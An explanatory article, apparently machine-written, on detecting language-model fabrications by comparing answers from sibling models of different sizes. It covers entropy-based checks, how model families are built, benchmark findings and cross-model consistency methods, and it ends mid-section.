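# Using disagreement between sibling models of different sizes to detect fabrication

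## What are fabrication and sibling models?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text whether or not it is accurate. A fabrication is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Many developers release their models in several sizes under one name. These are sibling models, and they largely share training data and methods. One proposed way to detect fabrications is to ask two siblings the same question and treat disagreement as a warning.

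In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B what the protein STARD10 does. This Meta model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It answered that STARD10 restrains a signalling pathway called mTOR by inhibiting two protein complexes. The answer is false, since STARD10 transfers lipids, but nothing in its wording shows the error. LLaMA 2 Chat also comes in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Suppose someone asks the 13-billion version the same question and it describes a role in cell division. A reader who knows no biology now has a reason to look the protein up. If both sizes had named lipid transfer, the reader would have had some reason to trust the answer, though how much depends on whether both could have learned the same mistake. In such a comparison, the model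 whose answer is in doubt is the target, and the second model is the checker, or "verifier" in many papers.

Fabrication is still common in the strongest models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. These rates come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* benchmark, which divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. So when Astra did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about six times in ten. Wrong answers make up a smaller share of all questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, answered 79% correctly, and its net score of 67 (correct minus wrong) implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at one setting, has a hallucination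 rate of only 4%. The benchmark does not separate fabrications from misconceptions that a model learned in training, so these rates probably overstate fabrication somewhat.

### Tokens, probabilities and chance

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This random selection is called sampling, and it is why the same question can produce different answers.

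A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. At temperatures close to zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token.

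Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are before one is drawn. It is calculated as −Σ p ln p, the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.33, and an even split among four tokens gives 1.39. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens in a text were. It is *e* raised to the average of their negative log-probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 has a perplexity of about 2.5, as if each token had been picked from two and a half equally likely ones.

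Cross-model perplexity uses the probabilities a second model assigns to an answer, instead of those from the model that wrote it. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such a score measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, not the first model's.

### Which errors could a second model expose?

Researchers usually call all false output "hallucination", a word that covers several faults with different causes. Farquhar and colleagues single out confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that initializes random sampling). When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, on one try and the incorrect G12D on the next, under identical instructions. Confabulations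 are the fabrications that a second model has the best chance of exposing, because nothing leads it to the same arbitrary answer as the first.

Comparing siblings will often miss errors learned from false training text. If both siblings trained on web pages that repeat a common misconception, both will tend to repeat it and so agree. The same applies to false answers that a developer's training happened to reward, if the whole family went through that training. Comparison can reveal some failures of reasoning, since a larger sibling may get through a calculation that defeats a smaller one, but the disagreement then signals a hard problem rather than a missing fact.

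A small checker looks least dependable when the fault to detect is misreading a supplied document. *OnionEval* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked models from three families for a yes-or-no verdict on true and false statements, such as the claim that aliens invented the Segway, first on their own and then inside a short story about someone reading a book. On the bare statements, Llama 3.1 8B was right 98.5% of the time, ahead of its 70-billion sibling at 91.5%. Inside the story, the large model still reached 89.1%, while the small one fell to 0.15%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so misreading alone can hardly explain the small model's score. The study also counted any reply that failed to address the question as an error and cut replies off at 32 tokens, which may account for much of the drop. The gap between Google's Gemma 2 models is less extreme and perhaps more informative. Both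 the 9-billion and the 27-billion version scored about 94% on bare statements, but in the story they scored 35% and 81%. Comparing those two on a document task would flag many disagreements that had nothing to do with fabrication by the larger one.

Papers don't agree on what these terms mean. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Their own definition of "confabulation" is almost the reverse of the earlier one. They rephrase a question, vary the instructions and change the sampling settings. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion"; if none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. Under that test the sotorasib error is not a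 confabulation, since the model answers correctly on some tries. The two definitions, both from papers Yarin Gal co-wrote, do overlap where a model gives a different wrong answer each time.

### How developers make siblings

How much a checker can add depends partly on how it was made. The most direct way to build a family is to train each size from scratch. Every model starts from random parameters and learns separately from the same or similar text, so the siblings share data but no parameters. Training a whole family this way takes a lot of computation, an amount that *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), which describes the expansion of an openly documented multilingual family, calls prohibitive.

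The method that takes less compute starts with a finished large model. Developers first prune it, which means removing parts of it. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) reports two ways of reducing Llama 3.1 8B to about 4 billion parameters. One shortened the model's internal vectors from 4,096 numbers to 3,072 and narrowed its inner layers. The other kept these widths and removed 16 of the model's 32 layers. Pruning damages the model, so developers then repair it by distillation, with the large model as teacher and the pruned one as student.

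In ordinary training, the text supplies one correct next token at each step. In distillation, the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum, over all tokens, of the teacher's probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the teacher assigns 0.7 and 0.3 to two tokens and the student assigns 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.08. It reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Distillation of the pruned Llama models left out the ordinary objective entirely, so nothing rewarded the student for predicting the actual word in the text. A student that matches its teacher perfectly will also assign 0.7 to a false completion if the teacher does.

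The method has spread because it saves compute. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reduced a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and then to 4 billion. The 4-billion model made in these two steps scored 12% higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, than one reduced in a single step. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) compares two 1.8-billion-parameter models from the Korean–English Mi:dm 2.0 family. The pruned and distilled model beat the one trained from scratch on most benchmarks and used roughly 4.5 times less compute.

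Developers differ in how much they disclose about these relationships. Mistral is unusually explicit. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that the company pruned Mistral Small 3.1 to 14 billion parameters, then pruned the result to 8 billion and again to 3 billion, with Mistral Small 3.1 as the teacher at every stage. The three smaller models are therefore siblings that all descend from one model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is a wider family, with eight sizes that have downloadable weights, the smallest under 1 billion parameters, according to *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*. For the previous generation, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes smaller models learning from larger ones during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Outsiders have much less information about closed models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol share a version number and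 a release date, but this doesn't establish whether one descends from the other or whether they trained on the same text.

### Checks that need only one model

A second model is worth adding only if it improves on checks that use the target model alone. Most of these checks rely on self-consistency, which is how closely one model's repeated answers to the same question agree in meaning. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) samples several further outputs and measures how far they contradict each sentence of the original. The intuition is that answers grounded in knowledge are more consistent with each other (*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, 2026).

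Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, turns the same intuition into a single number. Plain entropy over whole answers misleads, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as three outcomes although they state one fact. Their procedure therefore works on meanings:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one logically implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) makes that judgement.
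3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups. Where a developer hides token probabilities, the share of answers in each group serves instead, and it performs about as well.

Farquhar and colleagues print three of the resampled answers for several questions. For STARD10, the three answers describe three different functions, so each group holds a third of the answers and the entropy is ln 3, or 1.10. When the question is which country has fado as its national music, all three answers are Portugal, so the entropy is 0. For the date of a British broadcaster's digital launch, one answer gives 1998 and two give 1 October 1998. The grouping step treats these as different meanings, so the entropy is 0.64 and the method wrongly flags a correct answer.

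Long texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied.

Researchers mostly compare such methods by their AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a check gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three right answers' scores, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.83. The AUROC doesn't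 determine what score should trigger a warning, or how many warnings will be false when wrong answers are rare.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for the LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral families and for sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Those models are now several generations old. It is also unclear how well such scores measure the detection of confident errors. When Kim and colleagues re-examined 14 hallucination detection methods, the methods flagged confident errors less often than answers in which the model openly expressed uncertainty, which users can usually recognize without a detector.

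Generating ten answers to check each question takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of the entropy to reach the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) needs only one answer. Its score combines the answer's average and peak token entropy, calibrated against a reference distribution. Across eight question sets and ten models, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the multi-sample methods. If that holds up in practice, a sibling comparison has to compete with a check that requires almost no extra compute.

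Neither resampling nor grouping can detect a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that a model repeats every time. Its semantic entropy is 0, the same as that of the correct answer about fado. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such cases from their claims. Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University who took no part in the work, said in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* that it "only covers one little corner of this space".

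## Why would a model of a different size expose a fabrication?

A second model can sometimes reveal the self-consistent errors that resampling misses. The two models will disagree if the second has learned a fact that the target hasn't, or if neither has learned it and they fabricate different answers. Choosing a sibling of a different size makes it more likely that one model has learned a fact the other hasn't. It is much less certain that the siblings will fabricate different answers when neither has learned the fact.

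### Larger siblings recall more rare facts

Even small models learn facts that thousands of web pages repeat, so size matters mainly for rarer facts. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, wrote 1,094 questions from web pages that a standard quality filter had rejected as training data, and had models answer from memory. An answer failed if it contained no accepted fact or included a wrong one. Among the Qwen3.5 siblings, the failure rate fell at every step up in size, from 81% at 2 billion parameters to 42% at 9 billion, 25% at 27 billion and 8.5% at 397 billion. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, it fell from 74% for the smallest to 30% for the 31-billion-parameter version.

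Each question in that test has at least two accepted answers, because reputable sources disagree. Some give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The largest Qwen3.5 model gave some but not all of the accepted answers to 59% of the questions. Two sibling models could therefore give different dates without either fabricating one.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. A verification service that Smith co-founded then looked for each reference in publication databases. It fully verified 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B and classed 42% as unverifiable. The figures were 63% and 18% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and 72% and 13% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Many of the remaining references were real papers with a wrong detail, such as the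 year. The largest Llama model also recalled more obscure work. The real papers it recalled had a median of 806 citations, compared with 2,419 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to 16 models from four families. It predicts the quality of a model's references, on a scale from 0 to 1, as σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19). P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For climate change, with about 1.2 million works, the formula gives 0.26 at 8 billion parameters and 0.81 at 405 billion. For preventing rural school dropout, with 32 works, it gives 0.04 and 0.35. These values are rough, since the formula explains only 60% of the variation, but they show why even a larger checker can't be relied on to know very obscure subjects.

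Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar pattern across 93 models from 19 developers. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the share of factual questions that a model answered correctly. The gain depended on how obscure the facts were. Li sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty, and the gain was 7 points at the easiest level, 30 at the fourth and 2 at the hardest. A size difference should therefore help most with moderately obscure facts, because siblings of any size tend to answer correctly about common facts and usually guess about the rarest.

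This gap doesn't seem to be shrinking in newer small models. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no significant improvement in factual recall at a given size, although scores on reasoning tests rose quickly. Better training can let a model reason as well with fewer parameters, but the model still has to store individual facts, such as a museum's founding date. A small sibling that matches a large one at mathematics may therefore recall far fewer facts.

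Li's selection of questions makes the advantage of size look more consistent than it is. Li ranked the questions by running them through six models of increasing capability, four of them from Qwen, and discarded the roughly 15% that a weaker model answered correctly and a stronger one did not. Some of those questions were presumably ambiguous. Others may have concerned facts that only the weaker model could recall, and on such questions a small checker could correct a large target.

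A model may also store a fact without being able to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including four sizes of Gemma 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. They concluded that a larger model stores more facts but is not necessarily better at recalling the ones it has stored.

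GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the strongest models tested, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without reasoning first. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but couldn't be recalled directly. So if the target is already very large, letting it reason for longer may recover some of the facts a bigger sibling would have supplied.

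### Larger siblings do not reliably abstain more

A model that lacks a fact can abstain instead of inventing an answer. If larger models did this more often, they would make better checkers, because the answers they did give would usually reflect knowledge. The evidence is mixed, and in some model families the largest model abstains least.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for three siblings on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. The largest, gpt-5-thinking, answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, leaving 5% unanswered. The mini version answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, leaving 52% unanswered. The nano version's figures were 11%, 31% and 58%. The largest model gave far more correct answers than its siblings, but also more wrong ones. If it were the target, its answers would often need checking, but the mini version would leave about half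 of such questions unanswered, giving nothing to compare.

Artificial Analysis (2025) found a gap in the same direction between two Anthropic models. When they lacked the right answer, Claude 4.5 Haiku gave a wrong one 28% of the time, and the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so 48% of the time.

Wider comparisons find no consistent effect of size on hallucination or abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that larger models are more accurate but don't consistently have lower hallucination rates. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), which gave models retrieved documents to work from, accuracy rose with size across 20 open-weight models (a correlation of 0.60), but the rate of correct abstention was not significantly correlated with size. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), however, larger reasoning models tended to abstain better. This may be because its questions had no answer,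 which a model can sometimes work out, whereas it cannot work out a date it never learned.

Whether a model guesses or refuses seems to depend more on its training than its size. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's older o4-mini was about as accurate as the GPT-5 mini model, at 24%, but it answered 75% of the questions wrongly, compared with 26% for the GPT-5 model. Li likewise found that guessing depends strongly on a model's developer and generation. On obscure facts, GPT-4.1 and its mini sibling almost never refused, while the mini and nano versions of GPT-5 nearly always did when they lacked the answer. How often a checker guesses can therefore change from one release to the next, even if its knowledge doesn't.

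### When both models are guessing

Suppose neither sibling knows when a small museum opened. If each picks at random from 20 plausible years, they will name the same year one time in 20. More generally, the chance that both give the same wrong answer is Σ pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the target gives wrong answer i and qᵢ is the probability that the checker does.

The two models are unlikely to give the same wrong answer if their guesses are widely spread or if they favour different answers. They can agree often if they share a favourite. For example, if both give one wrong year a probability of 0.6 and two other wrong years 0.2 each, they give the same wrong year 44% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, both would choose the favourite and agree every time.

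Resampling a single model can already detect guesses that vary widely between samples. A second model can also expose a wrong guess that the first model repeats in nearly every sample. If the target gives 1923 a probability of 0.95 and the checker gives 1931 the same probability, each model will nearly always repeat its own answer when resampled, but comparing the two shows that at least one is wrong. A sibling's usefulness therefore depends on how often its most likely guesses differ from the target's.

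A sibling of a different size may not always expose a fabrication. The smallest models that Smith and colleagues tested filled in templates instead of inventing freely. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were the same book with different years. If this repetition comes from the most frequent patterns in the training text, a sibling trained on the same text may well share it. Li found that models from different developers almost never give the same wrong answer about a rare fact, while variants built on the same weights do so on 30–55% of the questions that both get wrong. Siblings of different sizes come from the same developer but don't share weights in that way, so neither result shows how often their errors coincide.

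### A larger sibling as a stand-in for the truth

The idea of using a larger sibling as a substitute for the truth goes back to Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. They wanted to separate two reasons a model may be uncertain about the next token. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", only one country fits, so uncertainty means the model lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). After "Vänern is", many continuations are acceptable, so some uncertainty would remain however much the model had learned (aleatoric uncertainty). Entropy alone does not distinguish the two, although only epistemic uncertainty is a sign of likely fabrication.

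Nobody knows the true probability of every next word in ordinary text. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore assumed that a much larger model comes closer to it, and used true siblings to label the uncertainty of small models. Their main pairs were LLaMA 7B with LLaMA 30B or 65B, and Pythia 1.4B with Pythia 12B. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run the same text through both models. For LLaMA, this was Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, so that the large model could not have memorized them.
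2. Keep the tokens at which the small model is uncertain, for example those with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. (Entropy in bits uses logarithms to base 2, so this range corresponds to an even choice among four to eight tokens.)
3. Label each token by the large model's entropy. If it is close to zero, the small model's uncertainty counts as epistemic. If it is also between 2 and 3 bits, the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Discard everything in between.
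4. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers.

Once trained, the probe uses only the small model to estimate whether the larger sibling would be confident at a given point in the text.

On new Wikipedia text, the linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 for LLaMA 7B with 30B, 0.93 for 7B with 65B and 0.87 for the Pythia pair. These scores measure how well the probe separates the two labels, not how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. The best threshold on the small model's own entropy reached only 0.54 for the LLaMA pairs, partly because the selected tokens all had similar entropy. The probes also worked on text unlike their training data, though less well. For LLaMA, the AUROC ranged from 0.79 on computer code and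 European Parliament proceedings to 0.88 on a question-and-answer site, and for Pythia it fell to 0.67 on code. Some of these results are therefore lower than the summary figure of "above 0.8" given by Ahdritz and colleagues.

Ahdritz and colleagues discarded the intermediate tokens, which made the task easier than any real use would be. When they kept those tokens and split the labels at 1 bit, accuracy for LLaMA 7B paired with 65B dropped from about 85% to about 75%.

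They also tried a method that needs no training and no larger model. They showed the small model the text followed by one possible next token, then presented the text again and measured the entropy of its next-token prediction. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge should tend to copy the suggestion, which lowers its entropy. The method gave AUROCs of about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B, but did little better than guessing on the Pythia models.

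The main weakness, which Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge, is that the large model also lacks some facts. If neither sibling has learned a date, both are uncertain, and the procedure gives that token the same label as one with many good alternatives. A confident mistake by the large model causes the opposite problem, because the label depends on the model's confidence and not on whether it is right. The researchers never checked whether a statement was false. Their experiments show that a small model's activations contain information about which tokens a larger sibling can predict confidently, but not that the pair can detect fabrications.

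### A worked example

An invented example shows how much it matters which sibling does the checking. Suppose two siblings answer 1,000 factual questions without abstaining, and the large model gets 800 right and the small one 600.

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 560 | 40 |
| Small model wrong | 240 | 160 |

If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 80 questions (20% of 40% of 1,000). The assumed number here is 160, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. They give the same wrong answer on 96 of these and different wrong answers on 64. They also disagree whenever only one of them is wrong, which happens on 240 + 40 questions, so they disagree on 240 + 40 + 64 = 344 questions in total.

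Suppose first that the large model is the target and the small one checks it. The small model disagrees with 104 of the large model's 200 wrong answers, so the check catches 52% of the errors. It also disagrees with 240 correct answers, so only 30% of the answers it flags are wrong. Since 20% of all the large model's answers are wrong, a flag is only weak evidence against any one of them.

The same 344 disagreements are much more informative when the check is used to find the small model's errors. They include 304 of that model's 400 errors, so the check catches 76% of the errors, and 88% of its flags are correct.

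The models agree on 656 answers, and 96 of these (14.6%) are wrong. The overall error rate is 40% for the small model and 20% for the large one, so agreement lowers the estimated chance of error much more for the small model's answers than for the large model's.

Now suppose that the siblings share only 32 errors instead of 96, with everything else unchanged. They then disagree on 408 questions, and both directions improve:

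| Target | Shared errors | Errors caught | Flags that are correct | Agreed answers that are wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 96 | 52% | 30% | 14.6% | 0.61 |
| Small model | 96 | 76% | 88% | 14.6% | 0.85 |
| Large model | 32 | 84% | 41% | 5.4% | 0.77 |
| Small model | 32 | 92% | 90% | 5.4% | 0.93 |

In this AUROC, disagreement scores 1, agreement scores 0, and a tie between a wrong answer and a right one counts as half.

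A wrong answer escapes the check only if the checker gives the same wrong answer. The general rule is therefore:

share of errors caught = 1 − (shared errors ÷ target's errors)

With 96 shared errors, this gives 1 − 96/200 = 52% for the large model and 1 − 96/400 = 76% for the small one.

The rule also explains why a more accurate checker is safer. A checker cannot share more errors with its target than it makes. If a large checker makes 200 errors and a small target makes 400, the checker must catch at least half of the target's errors, even if the target repeats all of the checker's. If the small model checks the large one instead, it might catch none, because its 400 errors could include all 200 of the large model's.

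A false alarm occurs when the target is right and the checker is wrong. This happens on 240 questions if the small model is the checker and on 40 if the large model is. Reducing the number of shared errors doesn't change either figure, so a weak checker will keep flagging right answers no matter how independent its mistakes are.

The drawback of using the larger model as the checker is that its answer is already available and usually better than the smaller model's. In the original example, the large model is right on 240 of the 344 disagreements and the small model on 40, so a user would do well to take the large model's answer. The most capable model in a family has no larger sibling, so a weaker one has to check it. That comparison catches many errors only if the two models rarely make the same mistake.

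## How can two models' answers be compared?

Two models' answers are easy to compare when they have a fixed form, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. A program can ignore capitalization and punctuation and check whether the remaining text is identical. This exact matching fails on free text. If the target answers "Chris Rea" and the checker answers "The singer was Chris Rea", the program reports a disagreement that doesn't exist. Testing whether one answer contains the other fixes that case but can produce false agreement, because "Elkie Brooks, not Chris Rea" also contains "Chris Rea".

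### Comparing meaning instead of words

Researchers compare what the answers mean, usually using another model. An entailment model is a small classifier that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far one text implies another. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A general language model can also act as the judge, with instructions that define what counts as agreement. *Do I Really Know?* (2026), for example, tells the judge to decide only whether two responses name the same person, place or other entity, and to ignore whether either is correct. Without that instruction, the judge's assessment of which answer is correct could affect the comparison.

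The choice between embeddings and entailment seems to matter more when the answers come from different models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tried both on the same trivia questions in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. When they compared each target model's answers with those of other models, the average AUROC over five targets was 0.82 with embeddings and 0.86 with entailment. When they compared each target only with its own repeated answers, the average was 0.77 with both. Perhaps different models phrase the same answer in more varied ways than one model does, and embeddings pick up phrasing as well as content.

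Even a good judge of meaning can go wrong if it compares answers without their questions. "Yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "no" to "Does 3691 have any factors besides 1 and itself?" *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early study of checking with a second model, therefore compared question-answer pairs. The target and a checker each answered ten rewordings of the original question, and the warning score rose with the share of pairs that differed in meaning from the original pair. Rewording can expose a self-consistent error even without a checker. In one example, the target repeatedly answered that 3691 is not prime, giving false factors such as 7 and 13, but answered correctly when the question was phrased differently.

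Adding a second model improved detection on one of two sets of open questions. The target was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the checkers came from other developers. On multi-step questions, resampling the target gave an AUROC of 0.74, rewording the question gave 0.81, and putting the rewordings to the 33-billion-parameter checker Guanaco gave 0.88. On real search queries, the same methods gave 0.71, 0.77 and 0.73, so the checker did worse than rewording alone. On questions about US senators, where all the tested answers were false, rewording detected 97% of them, Guanaco 46%, and the smaller Falcon 7B 21%. The two checkers detected fewer because they often declined to answer.

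### Comparing long answers piece by piece

A biography may be right in ten sentences and wrong in one, so a single verdict on the whole text does little to locate the error. One alternative is to split both answers into separate claims and measure their overlap. *HalluScan* (2026) does this for repeated answers from one model, dividing the number of claims that two answers share by the number of distinct claims in either. If the target makes four claims, the checker makes five and they share three, the overlap is three out of six, or 0.5. This measure counts an omission as a disagreement, even if both answers are accurate.

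A better comparison distinguishes a contradiction from silence. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, built a system called Finch-Zk that works as follows:

1. Prepare seven versions of the user's prompt. One is unchanged, and the others add background, split the question into parts or ask for at least 1,000 words, for example.
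2. Collect ten answers by rotating through these prompts and four models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.
3. Split the target's answer into sentences.
4. Have a judge model, Claude 3 Haiku, compare each sentence with each of the ten answers. It decides whether the answer supports the sentence, contradicts it or contains too little to tell.
5. Calculate a weighted average for each sentence. A contradiction scores 1 with a weight of 4, support scores 0 with a weight of 2, and a neutral verdict scores 0.5 with a weight of 1.

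The system counts a sentence as contradicted if its score is at least 0.67, and labels the whole answer "non-factual" if it contains even one such sentence. Suppose five answers contradict a sentence, three support it and two are neutral. The score is (5 × 4 × 1 + 2 × 1 × 0.5) ÷ (5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1), or 21 ÷ 28 = 0.75, so the sentence counts as contradicted even though only half the answers contradict it.

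In a passage about the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, Finch-Zk flagged one of eleven sentences. That sentence wrongly stated that his doctorate was from Berkeley instead of Brandeis University. It also included his year and place of birth, in which the system reported no error. A sentence can therefore be too large a unit for comparison, although the judge's written explanation identified the part that was wrong.

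Goel and colleagues tested Finch-Zk on FELM, a set of 847 ChatGPT answers that people had labelled sentence by sentence. When Finch-Zk marked an answer as non-factual, it was right 84% of the time, and it found 53% of the non-factual answers. A version of SelfCheckGPT was right 74% of the time and found 54%. Results for single sentences were weaker, and only 46% of the sentences Finch-Zk flagged were wrong.

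These figures are weaker evidence for the value of a second model than they appear, because Goel and colleagues generated SelfCheckGPT's comparison answers with Claude 4 Sonnet, not with ChatGPT. Both systems therefore checked the target against other models, and the test compares using one such model with using several. The difference was small. Finch-Zk's F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors found, was 65.1 with four models and 62.0 when all ten answers came from Claude 4 Sonnet. Replacing the judge, Claude 3 Haiku, with Llama 4 Scout had a much larger effect, raising F1 to 76.3. At least in this test, improving how the answers were compared mattered more than drawing them from more models.

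Goel and colleagues isolated the effect of other models in a different experiment, which used the detected errors to correct Claude 4 Sonnet's answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. Claude got 71.7% right both on its own and when all the comparison answers came from Claude itself. With answers from all four models, it got 75.8% right, a gain of eight questions. Detection alone made each answer about 36 times as expensive. Using three comparison answers and judging all sentences at once reduced this to about eight times.

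Whether a different checker helps probably depends on how capable it is, though the two studies described here didn't use siblings. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) has a model produce an answer's key facts again and checks whether they match. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B detected errors about as well in their own answers as in each other's, with scores that differed by at most 0.03. In *PROVE* (2026), which studied questions about medical images, the AUROC was 0.726 when models verified their own answers and 0.821 when GPT-5.4 verified them. But GPT-5.4 was also much better than the other models at verifying its own answers (0.801, against about 0.65), so some of the gain presumably reflects its ability rather than its independence.

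### What a second model adds to resampling

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, measured more directly how much a checker adds to the information in the target's own answers. They asked the target the same question ten times at temperature 1, and an entailment model scored every pair of answers to fill a 10-by-10 matrix. The checker also answered the question ten times, and a second matrix held the scores between each of the target's answers and each of the checker's. The mean pairwise distance of either matrix is 1 minus the average of its entries. It is close to 0 when the answers agree and close to 1 when they conflict.

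One test question was who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Llama 3 70B wrongly named Elkie Brooks nine times and correctly named Chris Rea once. With a perfect entailment model, 82 of the 100 pairwise entries would be 1 (9 × 9 for Brooks and one for Rea), and the distance would be 0.18. The measured value was 0.183, which suggests a fairly confident answer. Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model from another developer, named Chris Rea all ten times. The distance between the two models' answers was 0.922, a much stronger sign of the error than resampling Llama had given.

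Better formulas for self-consistency would probably not have closed that gap. Semantic entropy and similar scores each reduce the target's matrix to a single number. To estimate the best result any such formula could achieve, Xue and colleagues trained a small neural network on matrices labelled by whether the answer was wrong. In tests on three targets and two question sets, the best existing score came very close to the network's result. A trained network can only approximate the true limit, but this suggests that better formulas could extract little more from the target's answers alone.

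When the network also received the matrix that compares target and checker, its AUROC rose. This happened even in some cases where the checker was weaker than the target. A simple weighted average did nearly as well as the network:

warning score = (1 − λ) × distance within the target + λ × distance between target and checker

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the checker gets.

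#### Asking the checker only some of the time

Generating ten more answers to every question is expensive, so Xue and colleagues proposed a rule with two stages:

1. Calculate the distance within the target's ten answers. If it is below a threshold t₁, accept the answer. If it is above a higher threshold t*, flag it.
2. If the distance lies between the thresholds, ask the checker ten times and calculate the distance between the two models. Flag the answer if this reaches a third threshold, t₂.

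The share of questions that reach the second stage is *p*. Setting the thresholds requires questions with known answers (400 in these experiments).

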